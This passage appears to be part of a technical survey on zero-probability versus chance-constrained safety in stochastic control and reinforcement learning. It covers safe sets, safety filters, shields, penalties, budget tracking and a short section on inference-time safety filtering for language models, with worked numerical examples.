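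Both theorems concern a system with a fixed controller. The argument about maximum values also works when the controller is still to be chosen, with V(x) as the greatest probability that any policy achieves, provided that a best action exists in every state. The states where V is largest then form a controlled invariant set. A best action exists in every state if the set of available state-action pairs is closed, the actions come from a compact set, and the distribution of the next state depends continuously on the state and action together. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) includes these conditions in its definition of a continuous controlled process.

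### Reaching the safe set in time

In a finite MDP, the result needs no continuity assumption. From every state that the elimination algorithm deletes, the system has at least a fixed positive probability of entering the forbidden set F within a fixed number of steps, whatever the controller does. A run that keeps returning to deleted states therefore enters F with probability one. So, except for a set of runs with probability zero, every run that never enters F eventually enters the maximal safe set and stays there.

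The robot's survival probabilities, 0.98 on the ledge and 0.9 on the slope, are its probabilities of getting back to the corridor. The plans that use a 5 per cent tolerance work similarly. Whether the controller counts crossings or chooses at random at the start, the robot ends up staying in the dock or the corridor for good in at least 95 per cent of runs.

In a finite model, an infinite-horizon chance constraint therefore requires the system, with probability at least 1 − δ, to reach a safe set before it enters the forbidden set, and then to stay there. Within this safe set, the probability of ever entering the forbidden set is zero. Zero-probability and chance-constrained approaches both require such a set to exist, and differ only in how much risk they let the system take outside it.

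Anyone computing the probability of staying safe forever has to find the safe set first, because the equations for that probability can have more than one solution. If the robot always heads for the dock and stays there, its survival probability from each allowed state is the average of the survival probabilities at the possible next states. Halving all four probabilities gives another solution of the same equations, and so does setting them all to zero. Tkachev and Abate show that, under the conditions of their theorem, the solution is unique exactly when the allowed set has no absorbing subset, meaning one that the system stays in with probability 1 once it enters. That unique solution is zero everywhere. In a finite model with a fixed policy, they find the largest absorbing subset with a graph search. Setting the survival probability to 1 on that subset leaves a system of linear equations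 with one solution.

The safe set may be small even if the system is almost certain to reach it. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the state is a point in a disc of radius 1, and each step multiplies its distance r from the centre by the absolute value of

0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d,

where d lies between −1 and 1. In the worst case d is 1 and the factor is 0.9 + r², so the maximal safe set contains only the points with r² ≤ 0.1, a tenth of the disc's area. But d has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a typical step roughly halves the distance to the centre. Even from the rim, the state leaves the disc at the first step only if d exceeds 0.357, about five standard deviations. A designer who insists on zero probability gives up nine tenths of the disc to avoid a risk of less than one in a million.

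With continuous states, Tkachev and Abate prove that surviving runs reach the absorbing set only under a stronger continuity condition, which requires the probability of landing in any given part of the allowed set to change continuously with the current state. Without this condition, a run may approach the absorbing set forever without reaching it. They study systems that multiply the state by a random number at each step. In the simplest case, the next state is x times a standard normal variable ξ, and the allowed interval is again from −1 to 1. The only absorbing subset is the point zero, and a run that starts elsewhere has zero probability of ever landing exactly on it.

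Such a run can still be very safe. The average of ln |ξ| is about −0.64, so over many steps the state shrinks by nearly half per step. Since ξ² has an average of one, the expected value of x² never rises, and the one-step test for a positive tolerance applies. The probability of ever leaving the interval is at most the square of the starting state, which is 1 per cent for a run that starts at 0.1.

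### A walk that drifts away from danger

An insurer's reserves may have no upper limit, in which case the theorem does not apply. Suppose the reserves change from x to x + 0.1 + w in each period, where w is the same Gaussian noise as before and 0.1 is the amount by which premiums exceed average claims. The insurer is ruined if its reserves fall below zero. From any level of reserves, a large enough loss in one period can ruin it, so no set of solvent states is invariant.

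The insurer may nevertheless survive for ever. The average of e^(−3.2w) is e^0.32, which cancels the effect of the drift on e^(−3.2x), so the expected value of e^(−3.2x) stays the same from one period to the next. This function exceeds 1 when the insurer is ruined, so the probability of ruin from starting reserves x is at most e^(−3.2x). The bound is 4.1 per cent for reserves of 1, 0.17 per cent for 2, and about one in nine million for 5. In the runs where the insurer survives, the reserves grow without limit, so they do not stay in any bounded set.

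The survival probability approaches one as the starting reserves grow, but no starting point has a survival probability of exactly one. Tkachev and Abate note that even without compactness, the probability of surviving forever is either zero from every state or has a least upper bound of one. To see why, let V(x) be the probability of surviving forever from state x, and let M be the least upper bound of V. A run that survives forever must survive the first n steps and then survive forever from the state it has reached, which has probability at most M. So V(x) is at most M times the probability of surviving n steps from x. As n grows, that probability approaches V(x), which gives V(x) ≤ M × V(x). If V(x) is positive for some x, M must be one. Compactness and continuity only ensure that some state attains the bound.

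The theorem requires continuity as well as compactness. Writing the reserves as y = 1/(1 + x) maps all solvent positions into the interval from 0 to 1, and surviving runs approach y = 0. Adding the point 0 makes the interval compact. If the system stays at 0 once there, that point is an invariant set and the theorem holds. If the system instead moves from 0 to insolvency, there is no invariant set, but the insurer's chances of survival from every other point are unchanged. The theorem does not apply in that case because the transition rule is discontinuous at 0.

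These examples contradict a common justification for finite horizons, that a system with unbounded disturbances will leave the allowed set in finite time with probability one. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) state this in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*. It is true when the allowed set is bounded and the noise is added to the state, as in the recentring example, but false for the insurer, whose allowed set is unbounded, and for the state multiplied by ξ, where the noise shrinks as the state approaches zero.

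With reserves of 2, the insurer therefore meets a 1 per cent tolerance over an infinite horizon, even though its maximal safe set is empty and no starting reserve gives zero probability of ruin. It is less clear how often this matters in engineering, because most physical quantities have both upper and lower limits. An insurer's reserves may also have an upper limit. If it pays out everything above 5 to its shareholders, its reserves lie in a compact interval and it will eventually be ruined with probability one.

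But ruin, though certain in the model, may take a very long time. Each payout raises the expected value of e^(−3.2x) by at most e^(−16), so an insurer that starts with reserves of 5 has at most an 11 per cent probability of ruin within a million periods. Its eventual ruin therefore matters little to current policyholders.

### Finite horizons and decay rates

When every controller eventually fails, an engineer can still ask how likely each one is to last for a given time. The recentring controller keeps its probability of failure below 1 per cent for 158 steps and below 5 per cent for 809. If better equipment reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 0.25 to 0.2, the maximal safe set is still empty, but the failure probability per step falls by a factor of 110, and the probability of failing within 100,000 steps falls from 99.8 per cent to 5.6 per cent.

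Some machines have a natural horizon, such as the length of a mission or the time between inspections, but for others any choice is somewhat arbitrary. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, avoid choosing a horizon by measuring how fast the survival probability shrinks over time. They point out that the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero from every state unless some controller can make the system safe with probability one, so it usually cannot be used to rank states.

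For a fixed policy, let Zₜ(x) be the probability of staying allowed for t steps from state x. For large t,

Zₜ(x) ≈ c φ(x) γᵗ,

where c is a constant. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the long-run proportion of surviving runs that survive one more step. It is the same for every starting state. The function φ compares the starting states, with larger values for safer ones. Together they satisfy

E[φ(next state)] = γ φ(x),

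with φ equal to zero after a failure. In mathematical terms, γ is the largest eigenvalue of the averaging operation on the left, and φ is its eigenfunction.

Suppose the robot crosses whenever it is in the corridor, so that it eventually falls with probability one. With φ set to 1 in the corridor, the equation gives γ on the ledge and 0.9/γ on the slope, and γ must satisfy

γ³ = 0.8γ + 0.18.

The solution is about 0.9908, so the robot's survival probability halves about every 75 steps. The value of φ is 0.991 on the ledge and 0.908 on the slope. Over any long period, a robot that starts on the slope is about 9 per cent less likely to survive than one that starts in the corridor.

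In the Gaussian example, γ is 0.9999367 under the recentring controller, so the survival probability halves about every 10,900 steps. Under the controller that aims for 0.25, γ is 0.99865 and the survival probability halves about every 510 steps. In both cases φ is the same in every allowed state, because the distribution of the next state does not depend on the current one.

If the robot always heads for the dock and stays there, γ is 1 and φ can be the probability of reaching the dock without falling. The equation is then the one for lasting safety. Jang and colleagues exclude this policy because they assume that the system can reach any allowed state from any other before it fails. They also assume that γ is clearly larger than the next eigenvalue. If the two are close, the approximation becomes accurate only after a long time.

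Comparing controllers by decay rate alone can lead to the wrong choice for a short mission. Suppose one controller fails with probability 0.5 at the first step and 0.0001 at each later step, while another fails with probability 0.0005 at every step. The first has the better γ, but the second is more likely to survive any mission shorter than about 1,700 steps.

Jang and colleagues define a similar function for pairs of a state and an action, which rates each action by its effect on long-run survival. They use it as a safety filter for robot policies that propose several actions at a time, including one for a robot arm that prepares food. Because it rates actions, the filter can choose between them even when the elimination algorithm would delete them all.

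### Probabilistic barrier functions

Mestres and colleagues adapt the control barrier function by requiring its inequality to hold only with high probability. Let h be a function that is non-negative exactly on the allowed set. It is a probabilistic barrier function for a one-step tolerance η if, in every allowed state x, some control satisfies

Pr(h(next state) ≥ αh(x)) ≥ 1 − η,

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. Since αh(x) is not negative, the next state is then allowed with probability at least 1 − η. After H steps, the system has stayed in the allowed set with probability at least (1 − η)ᴴ. If η is zero, this is a zero-probability guarantee for every horizon. For any positive η, the bound shrinks to zero as the horizon grows.

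To keep the probability of failure below 5 per cent over 1,000 steps, η must be at most 0.0000513. The recentring controller fails with probability 0.0000633 at each step, which is slightly above this limit.

Mestres and colleagues give two conditions that an engineer can use without knowing the full distribution of the noise. One needs only the mean of a quantity derived from h and an upper bound on that quantity, and the other needs its mean and variance. The Gaussian example, with h(x) = 1 − x² and α = 0, shows how conservative these conditions are.

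| What the engineer knows | Certified failure probability per step | Guaranteed probability of 20 safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and upper bound of h | 6.25% | 27.5% |
| Mean and variance of h | 0.88% | 83.8% |
| Full distribution | 0.0063% | 99.9% |

After recentring, h has a mean of 0.9375 and never exceeds 1, so it is zero or less with probability at most 6.25 per cent. Any higher probability would make the mean less than 0.9375. The second row uses Cantelli's inequality, under which a variable falls k or more standard deviations below its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + k²). Here k is about 10.6. The controller is the same in all three rows, so the weaker guarantees are due only to the engineer knowing less.

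Mestres and colleagues found the same conservatism in simulations of a four-legged robot in a narrow corridor. With a one-step tolerance of 10 per cent, their theorem guarantees only a 12 per cent probability of 20 safe steps, but far fewer runs failed than the guarantee allows. The condition based on the mean was also so strict that no control satisfied it once the noise had a standard deviation of 0.03, while the condition based on the mean and variance remained usable up to about 0.16.

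They also tested a real robot on a slanted ramp covered with slippery plates. A filter designed from recorded disturbances kept the robot within its limits in four of five runs. The robot consistently slid out of those limits with the unfiltered controller and with a filter that did not account for the disturbances.

### Probabilistic tubes

Some controllers plan a path in advance and must allow for noise pushing the system away from it. A probabilistic tube is a sequence of sets around the planned path, one for each future time, each containing the state at that time with at least a chosen probability. The controller keeps the whole tube inside the allowed set, so the path must stay some distance from the set's edge.

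If the controller in the Gaussian example steers back to the planned path at every step, the actual state is the planned state plus w. A 99 per cent tube extends 0.644 on either side of the path, so the path must stay between −0.356 and 0.356 to keep the tube inside the allowed set. The state is then in the allowed set with probability at least 99 per cent at each time.

This limits the probability of failure at each step, but, as with any such limit, the risk can still accumulate over the run. If the path stays at 0.356, the system has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing at each step and a 99.3 per cent chance of failing within 1,000 steps. The planner can keep the risk of the whole run to at most 5 per cent by dividing that tolerance equally between the steps, which follows from Boole's inequality, but the tube then becomes wider as the horizon grows.

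| Steps | Tolerance per step | Half-width of the tube | How far the path may go from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 1.01 | no path fits |

A path at zero fits for longer than any other, but even it stops fitting at a little under 800 steps. If the noise never exceeded 0.75, a tube of half-width 0.75 would contain every run forever, and the path could always go as far as 0.25 from zero.

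## What zero tolerance costs in performance

An agent that must never fail has to give up every action that could lead out of the maximal safe set, which may reduce its reward. Oh and colleagues prove that an agent learning with a suitable safety filter can still do as well, in the long run, as the best policy that never fails. They argue that strict safety constraints need not interfere with learning, although many reinforcement learning researchers believe they do and so expect a further loss.

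### Perfect filters and the filtered MDP

In a safety-critical MDP, as Oh and colleagues define it, the agent has to

maximise E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …]

subject to Pr(sₜ ∉ F for all t) = 1.

Let Ω* be the maximal safe set. In each state s of Ω*, the safe action set is

A(s) = {a : every state in the support of the next state lies in Ω*}.

In a finite MDP, this is the set of actions that the elimination algorithm leaves available in state s. A policy is admissible if it always chooses from this set.

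A perfect filter is a function φ that takes a state and a proposed action and returns the action the agent will take. For every state in Ω*, φ always returns a safe action, and it leaves the proposed action unchanged if that action is already safe. For the robot, the perfect filter replaces "cross" with "back" in the corridor and changes nothing else. If there are several safe replacements, the definition permits any of them.

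The filtered MDP treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm needs no information about the filter. Its states are those in Ω*, and the agent may propose any action. When the agent proposes a in state s, the next state and the reward are those of φ(s, a). If the robot proposes "cross", it therefore goes to the dock and earns the same reward as if it had proposed "back".

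### The separation theorem

The first of the theorem's three parts concerns safety during training. If every training run starts in Ω*, the system stays in Ω* with probability one, whatever the learning algorithm proposes. An agent can therefore explore at random, even before it has learned anything.

Many learning algorithms provably converge on any MDP with bounded rewards, a discount factor and rules that do not change over time. The filtered MDP meets these requirements if the filter stays fixed, so the same algorithms converge on it as long as their usual conditions hold there, including enough exploration and suitable step sizes. An engineer who keeps improving the filter during training loses this guarantee.

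The third part is about optimality. If the learned policy comes within ε of the best possible value in the filtered MDP from every state, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within ε of the best admissible policy in the original problem. The proof compares two equations for the best achievable value V. In the filtered MDP,

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ Σ P(s, φ(s, a), s′) V(s′) },

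and in the safety-critical MDP,

V(s) = max over a in A(s) of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) }.

As a ranges over all possible proposals, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the set of safe actions, A(s). The first property of the filter keeps φ(s, a) inside A(s), and the second lets the agent reach any action in A(s) by proposing it. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same set. With discounting, such an equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values are equal.

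A similar argument applies to individual policies. Passing a random proposal through φ gives a random choice from A(s), so a filtered policy is admissible and has the same return in both problems.

The proof uses both properties of the filter. A filter that also blocks some safe actions still protects the agent, but φ(s, a) then covers only part of A(s), and the best filtered policy may perform worse than the best admissible one. The theorem also requires Ω* to be nonempty, so it does not apply to the earlier example with Gaussian noise on a bounded interval.

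### What the robot gives up

The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best policy that never fails. That policy may earn much less than one that takes a small risk. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each crossing it begins and 0.1 for each step it spends at the dock, with a discount factor of 0.99. The table gives the average discounted reward for a robot that starts at the dock.

| Controller | Reward | Probability of ever falling |
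|---|---|---|
| Crosses at every opportunity | 24.1 | 1 |
| Crosses twice, then a third time with probability 0.54 | 11.3 | 0.05 |
| Trained and run with the perfect filter | 10.0 | 0 |
| Trained without the filter, then run with it | 5.0 | 0 |

No safe policy earns more than 10. An agent that trains with the filter learns to earn 10 by staying at the dock, as the theorem guarantees. Allowing a 5 per cent chance of entering the forbidden set raises the maximum by 1.3. If losing the robot is acceptable, a policy can earn 24.1.

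The last controller learned to cross before the engineer installed the filter. It keeps leaving the dock to cross, and the filter keeps sending it back, so it earns only half the time. Oh and colleagues note that earlier studies of safety filters found similar oscillations, known as chattering. They therefore recommend training the agent with the same filter it will have when deployed.

The loss from zero tolerance can be much larger. Suppose the corridor also has a bridge to a second dock, where the robot can stay forever and earn 1 per step. The bridge has a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing under the robot. A perfect filter forbids the bridge, so the best safe reward is still 10, while a robot allowed a one-in-a-million risk earns 98. The engineer gives up about nine tenths of the reward to avoid a risk that most owners would readily accept.

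In other systems, zero tolerance does not reduce performance, because the policy that earns the most reward never fails. This is likely when a failure also stops the agent from earning more reward.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

At a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Oh and colleagues presented tests of the theory on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. They used a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car must reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it gets more reward the faster it drives along a circle, and it must stay inside the wall. They trained each method with five random seeds and compared results after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

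A perfect filter was out of reach. By their account, the exact computation of the maximal safe set does not scale beyond six continuous dimensions, and the car's observations have 72 dimensions on Goal and 40 on Circle. They instead trained neural networks to approximate a fallback policy, which tries to avoid failure for as long as possible, and its safety value, which estimates how close the car would come to failure. From these they built two filters:

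- The value-based filter lets a proposed action through if the learned safety value is high enough, and otherwise uses the fallback action.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It lets the action through only if the car can come almost to a standstill in that time without a violation. A stationary car can stay where it is, so it is safe.

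Both filters worked with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm. One baseline was SAC without a filter, where each run ended at the first violation. The other was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations.

| Method | Violations during training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | none on either task | about equal to SAC alone | highest |
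| SAC, value-based filter | some, but fewer than either baseline | about equal to SAC alone | about equal to SAC alone |
| SAC alone | most on Circle, second most on Goal | similar to the filtered methods | below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | most on Goal, second most on Circle | much lower, but catches up with longer training | very low, but reaches the level of SAC alone with longer training |

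An agent without the filter can choose all the same actions as one with it, so its lower return on Circle must mean that it learned more slowly or settled on a worse policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that driving fast near the wall causes many crashes during exploration, and that the filter lets the agent spend its training on useful runs. The effect on learning speed was smaller on Goal, where the car can often take the shortest route without meeting an obstacle.

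These results support the claim that a filter need not hinder learning, but neither filter satisfies the assumptions of the theorem. The rollout-based filter rejects a safe action if its particular fallback policy cannot stop the car in time. A single simulated run proves an action safe only if the system has no randomness. The value-based filter can reject safe actions and accept unsafe ones, and Oh and colleagues chose its threshold separately for each task by comparing returns and violations.

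The experiments also provide little evidence of how much performance zero tolerance sacrifices. A violation ends the run for unfiltered SAC and forfeits all later reward, so the unfiltered agent already has an incentive to avoid the wall. Neither task offers a large gain for a small risk, as the bridge does.

The absence of violations applies only to the training of the task policy. The fallback policy needed two million training steps, 20 times as many as the Goal task. An engineer can reuse it for many tasks, because the filter does not depend on the reward. The comparison with CPO is also uneven, because CPO's networks had hidden layers of 64 neurons and SAC's had 256.

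### Shields and adversaries

A shield is a filter that an engineer computes from a finite abstraction of the system. The engineer divides the state space into cells and records, for each cell and action, every cell the system could reach from any point in the starting cell. The elimination algorithm then gives a list of safe actions for each cell. If the system is already a finite MDP, the engineer needs no abstraction and the result is a perfect filter.

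With continuous states, a shield can find the whole safe set and still forbid safe actions. In an earlier example, the next state was 1.2x + u + w, with control u between −1 and 1 and disturbance w between −0.4 and 0.4, and the maximal safe set ran from −3 to 3. If the cells are one unit wide with edges at the whole numbers, the elimination algorithm finds this set exactly after a few rounds. At x = 2.05, a perfect filter would allow any control up to 0.14, since 1.2 × 2.05 + 0.14 + 0.4 = 3. But the shield has to use one list of allowed controls for the whole cell from 2 to 3, and only u = −1 is safe at x = 3, so it allows only u = −1 at 2.05 too.

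Cells a tenth of a unit wide would allow controls up to 0.08 at the same point, so finer cells bring the shield closer to a perfect filter. But the number of cells grows quickly with the dimension. With 100 cells along each axis, a six-dimensional system has a trillion cells.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, consider the worst case for both reward and safety. They describe a game between a controller and an adversary that picks the disturbances. Within the largest set of states where the controller can stay safe against every adversary, they replace the safety constraint with a list of permitted actions for each state, much as the elimination algorithm does. The controller then maximises its reward against an adversary that tries to reduce it. This controller may get less reward under ordinary disturbances than one that maximises average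 reward.

Outside the safe set, the controller of Li and colleagues switches from maximizing reward to minimizing the severity of the worst violation. The separation theorem does not apply there, because it covers only states in Ω*. The controller accounts only for the worst outcome, so it would still treat the ledge and the slope alike.

### Large penalties

An engineer can also leave the agent's actions unrestricted and subtract a penalty from its reward when it fails. Practitioners often pick the penalty by trial and error. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) asked when such a penalty produces the best safe policy.

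In systems without randomness, a finite penalty for failure is provably enough if failure always follows within a time T of leaving the viability kernel. Discounting then multiplies the penalty by at least γᵀ, so a large enough penalty makes leaving the kernel worse than any safe policy. Safe policies never incur the penalty, so raising it further does not change which of them is best.

The required penalty can be very large, because it grows exponentially with T. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses reward at rate 1 until it reaches the far end, while a robot that has driven off the edge gains reward at rate 1 until it hits the floor. The penalty for hitting the floor must exceed

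τ(2 − e^(−L/(vτ))) e^(T/τ) − τ,

where L is the length of the shelf, v is the robot's speed and τ sets how quickly the agent discounts the future. With L = 1, v = 0.2 and τ = 1, the threshold is 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time, 295 if it lasts five, and about 43,900 if it lasts ten. An agent that discounts heavily barely notices a penalty that arrives late.

The penalty needed to make the agent avoid failure also depends on how the reward is designed. In a simulated satellite task, any positive penalty was enough when the agent earned reward only at the target orbit. When it also earned reward for passing near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to rise to 111, because the new reward drew the agent to states from which it could no longer avoid failure.

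Massiani and colleagues did not study random systems, but a similar result holds in a finite MDP with bounded rewards. Because the risk from deleted states has a positive lower bound, a large enough penalty outweighs whatever the agent could gain there. With the rewards in the robot table, the threshold is about 30.5, so the robot crosses until it falls when the penalty is 30 but stays at the dock when it is 31.

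The threshold depends on how likely a failure is. If the slope were a million times less likely to cause a fall, the penalty would have to be about 40 million, and the learning agent would be unlikely to discover it because it would almost never fall during training. A perfect filter would be the same in both cases.

No penalty makes the robot use a tolerance of 5 per cent. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the best permitted policy takes a risky action with probability 0.1. If the penalty is below 10, the agent always takes the risky action, and if it is above 10, it never does. At exactly 10 the agent is indifferent between all probabilities, so nothing leads it to choose 0.1. Penalties therefore suit zero tolerance better than a small positive one, which is a practical advantage of the stricter definition.

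The proof assumes that the agent finds an exactly optimal policy. With neural networks, changing the estimated value of an unsafe state can also change the estimates for nearby safe states. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still works in that case. Penalties also don't prevent failures during training, because the agent learns from them by failing.

### A budget carried in the state

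Some engineers tolerate a fixed amount of damage in each run but want no run to exceed it. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget to the state, so that the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. If d is the budget, cₜ the cost at step t and γ the discount factor for costs, the new variable z follows

z₀ = d and zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ.

Dividing by γ keeps the rule the same at every step. The costs are never negative, so once a run goes over budget, z stays below zero. Sootla and colleagues give the agent an infinite loss whenever z is negative, so any policy with a positive probability of going over budget has an infinite average loss. If the best policy has a finite average loss, it therefore stays within budget with probability one.

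Like the almost-sure cost limit in the survey by Wachi and colleagues, this guarantee amounts to zero-probability safety only when d is zero and the cost is incurred in F. In that case z stays at zero until the first failure, so the agent gets no useful information from the extra variable.

Training with infinite losses is difficult, so Sootla and colleagues replace infinity with a large number n. This turns the method into a penalty, and the results again depend on the penalty's size. In a double pendulum task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that went over budget, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased that number, which they attribute to numerical problems.

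In a pendulum task, three standard algorithms with the added budget variable stayed within the budget in every test run. In the more complex Safety Gym tasks, a few runs exceeded it. Most runs got as much reward as a standard algorithm that limits only the average cost, but in a few the agent gave up most of its reward to stay safe, which lowered the mean.

On the double pendulum, policies trained under a limit on average cost pursued the task from some starting states and safety from others, so the average was acceptable although many individual runs were not. Sootla and colleagues concede that their stricter constraint can be too restrictive for some applications and does not prevent violations during training.

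### Almost-sure constraints on language models

A large language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an MDP in which the state is the prompt and the response so far, and the action is the next token. Each action leads to only one possible next state, so all the randomness comes from the choice of tokens.

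A standard language model gives every token a positive probability at every step, so it has a positive probability of producing any harmful sentence of moderate length. Safety training can make that probability tiny, but making it zero requires something outside the model to block the sentence.

Ji and colleagues adapt the method of Sootla and colleagues. A separate model scores the harm in a response as the response grows, and the program tracks how much of a fixed budget is left. They prove that an optimal policy with a finite average loss keeps the accumulated score within the budget with probability one. Their version cannot handle a starting budget of zero, because it assigns an infinite loss as soon as the remaining budget reaches zero and would therefore rule out every response from the start.

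The program InferenceGuard samples several continuations from the language model, keeps the most promising ones and repeats this until the response is complete, rather than computing an optimal policy. A small network, trained on the language model's internal states, predicts whether each partial response will finish within the budget. If none of the samples can finish within it, the program has no safe continuation to choose.

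Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on a public set of prompts about harmful subjects, with a budget of 10. Every response from Beaver-7B-v3, which its developers had already trained for safety, stayed within the budget, compared with 91.04 per cent of responses from Alpaca-7B, which had no such training. InferenceGuard only approximates the policy that the theorem describes, so the other 9 per cent do not contradict the theorem, but users do not get the guarantee in the paper's title.

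Even an optimal policy would be safe only according to the scoring model, which Dai and colleagues trained in 2023. A harmful response counts as safe if this model gives it a low score, and so does a mildly harmful one that stays within the budget. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model misbehave) to future work.

On this measure, a program could reach 100 per cent for any language model by scoring each finished response and replacing any over budget with a fixed refusal, provided the refusal itself scores within the budget. Keeping the responses useful is harder. One competing method that Ji and colleagues tested stayed within the budget mainly by giving very short answers, which scored poorly for helpfulness.

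## What can be established from a model or from data

A perfect filter protects an agent only if the engineer knows which transitions are possible, whether from a model of the machine, from trials, or from both. An engineer can use a model to establish that the probability of failure is zero, but the conclusion may be false if the model omits a possible transition. Trials alone can never establish a zero probability, although they can support a chance constraint.

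### Errors in the model

An engineer can find the right safe set from a finite model even if its probabilities are wrong, as long as it has the right transitions. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* calls a model consistent if it gives positive probability to exactly those transitions that can happen, and proves that its safety calculation gives the same answer for a consistent model as for the true one.

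A model may also contain transitions that never happen. The elimination algorithm may then delete some safe actions, but every action it keeps is safe, because an action that cannot lead out of the safe set with the extra transitions included cannot do so without them. An engineer who is unsure whether a transition is possible should therefore include it and accept some loss of performance.

Leaving out a real transition is far more serious. Suppose "stay" at the dock has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a fall, and the engineer's model omits this. The algorithm then lists "stay" as safe, and a robot that always stays will eventually fall with probability one. With the true transitions, the algorithm deletes "stay" in its first round. The dock and the corridor remain safe, but only if the robot moves back and forth between them forever. With the rewards used earlier, this reduces the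 best safe reward from 10 to about 5.

If the fault is in the dock's floor, "go" carries the same risk as "stay". Neither action at the dock is then safe, nor is "back" in the corridor, and the maximal safe set is empty. Yet the robot's risk of falling during 1,000 steps at the dock is only about 0.1 per cent.

Chance constraints are sensitive to different errors. The table shows a plan, with a tolerance of 5 per cent, in which the robot crosses twice and then spends 1,000 steps at the dock.

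| What the model gets wrong | States that are truly safe with probability one | True risk of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | dock, corridor | 3.96% |
| The slope causes a fall with probability 0.13, not 0.1 | dock, corridor | 5.13% |
| "Stay" carries a one-in-a-million risk | dock, corridor, but without "stay" | 4.06% |
| Both actions at the dock carry that risk | none | 4.06% |

Only the error about the slope makes the plan violate the chance constraint, and it does not change the safe set. The faulty floor empties the safe set but raises the plan's risk by only 0.1 percentage points.

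If a model misstates the probability of any set of next states by at most ε, the risk over N steps changes by at most Nε, as with the random jumps that Tkachev and Abate add to a model. Leaving out a transition of probability ε misstates these probabilities by at most ε. Over an infinite horizon, however, the faulty floor makes a fall certain, so neither definition is satisfied.

### Trials without a failure

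Suppose that a controller completes n independent trials without a failure, and that each trial fails with the same unknown probability p. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3. A thousand trials without a failure give a bound of 0.3 per cent, and a million give a bound of three in a million. If p were above the bound, a record this good would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

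The bound is positive for every n, so no number of trials can show that p is zero. A robot that spends 1,000 steps at the faulty dock has a 99.9 per cent chance of still standing at the end. A fall becomes more likely than not only after about 693,000 steps there.

A chance constraint is much easier to support with trials. If 299 independent runs of the required length all succeed, the engineer can state with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure in such a run is below 1 per cent. This bound applies only to the controller, conditions and run length used in the trials, since a battery that always lasts 100 steps may fail at step 101.

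A single failure proves that the probability of failure is above zero, so the system does not meet the zero-probability definition of safety. It may still meet a chance constraint that tolerates a 1 per cent probability of failure.

To infer from data that a transition is impossible, an engineer needs an additional assumption about rare events. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* assumes that every possible transition has probability at least μ. N samples of an action then miss a given transition with probability at most (1 − μ)ᴺ, which is no more than e^(−μN). By Boole's inequality, the engineer sees every possible transition with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples of each action in each state is at least

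N = (1/μ) ln(2|S|²|A|/δ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Here δ is the probability that the data mislead the engineer, not a tolerated probability of failure. The factor of 2 is there because the paper also records whether each transition caused damage.

For the robot, with five states, at most two actions, μ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 77 samples of each action are enough. But if "stay" has a one-in-a-million risk, the assumed μ is too high, and 77 samples will miss the danger more than 99.99 per cent of the time. When they do, nothing in the data shows the error. With μ set to one in a million, the formula requires 7.6 million samples of each action.

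The paper argues that learning what is safe takes far fewer samples than learning a nearly optimal policy, for which the number grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)³, or a million when γ is 0.99. But if the rarest transition has probability μ = 10⁻⁶, 1/μ is also a million, so the advantage depends on how rare the hazards are.

### Learning from damage

An agent can also find out which actions are unsafe by taking them. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that receives a damage signal D after each step, which is 1 if something has gone wrong and 0 otherwise.

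In the simplest case, each machine in a row causes damage with its own unknown probability. The learner tries machines at random and discards each one the first time it causes damage, so each unsafe machine causes damage exactly once. Safe machines never cause damage, so the learner never discards them. A machine with damage probability p lasts 1/p trials on average, or about 1,000 trials when p = 0.001.

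With a positive tolerance, one failure is no longer enough to discard a machine. Suppose the learner accepts machines that fail up to 10 per cent of the time. Castellano and colleagues then use a sequential test, which uses a machine's whole record after each trial and discards the machine once the evidence against it is strong enough. The test compares a failure rate of 10 per cent with a lower rate that the designer chooses. If the lower rate is 5 per cent and the chance of wrongly discarding a machine at or below that rate is also 5 per cent, the test needs roughly 150 trials to reject a machine that fails just over 10 per cent of the time. That machine will cause damage about 15 times during those trials. The test gives no guarantee for machines with failure rates between 5 and 10 per cent.

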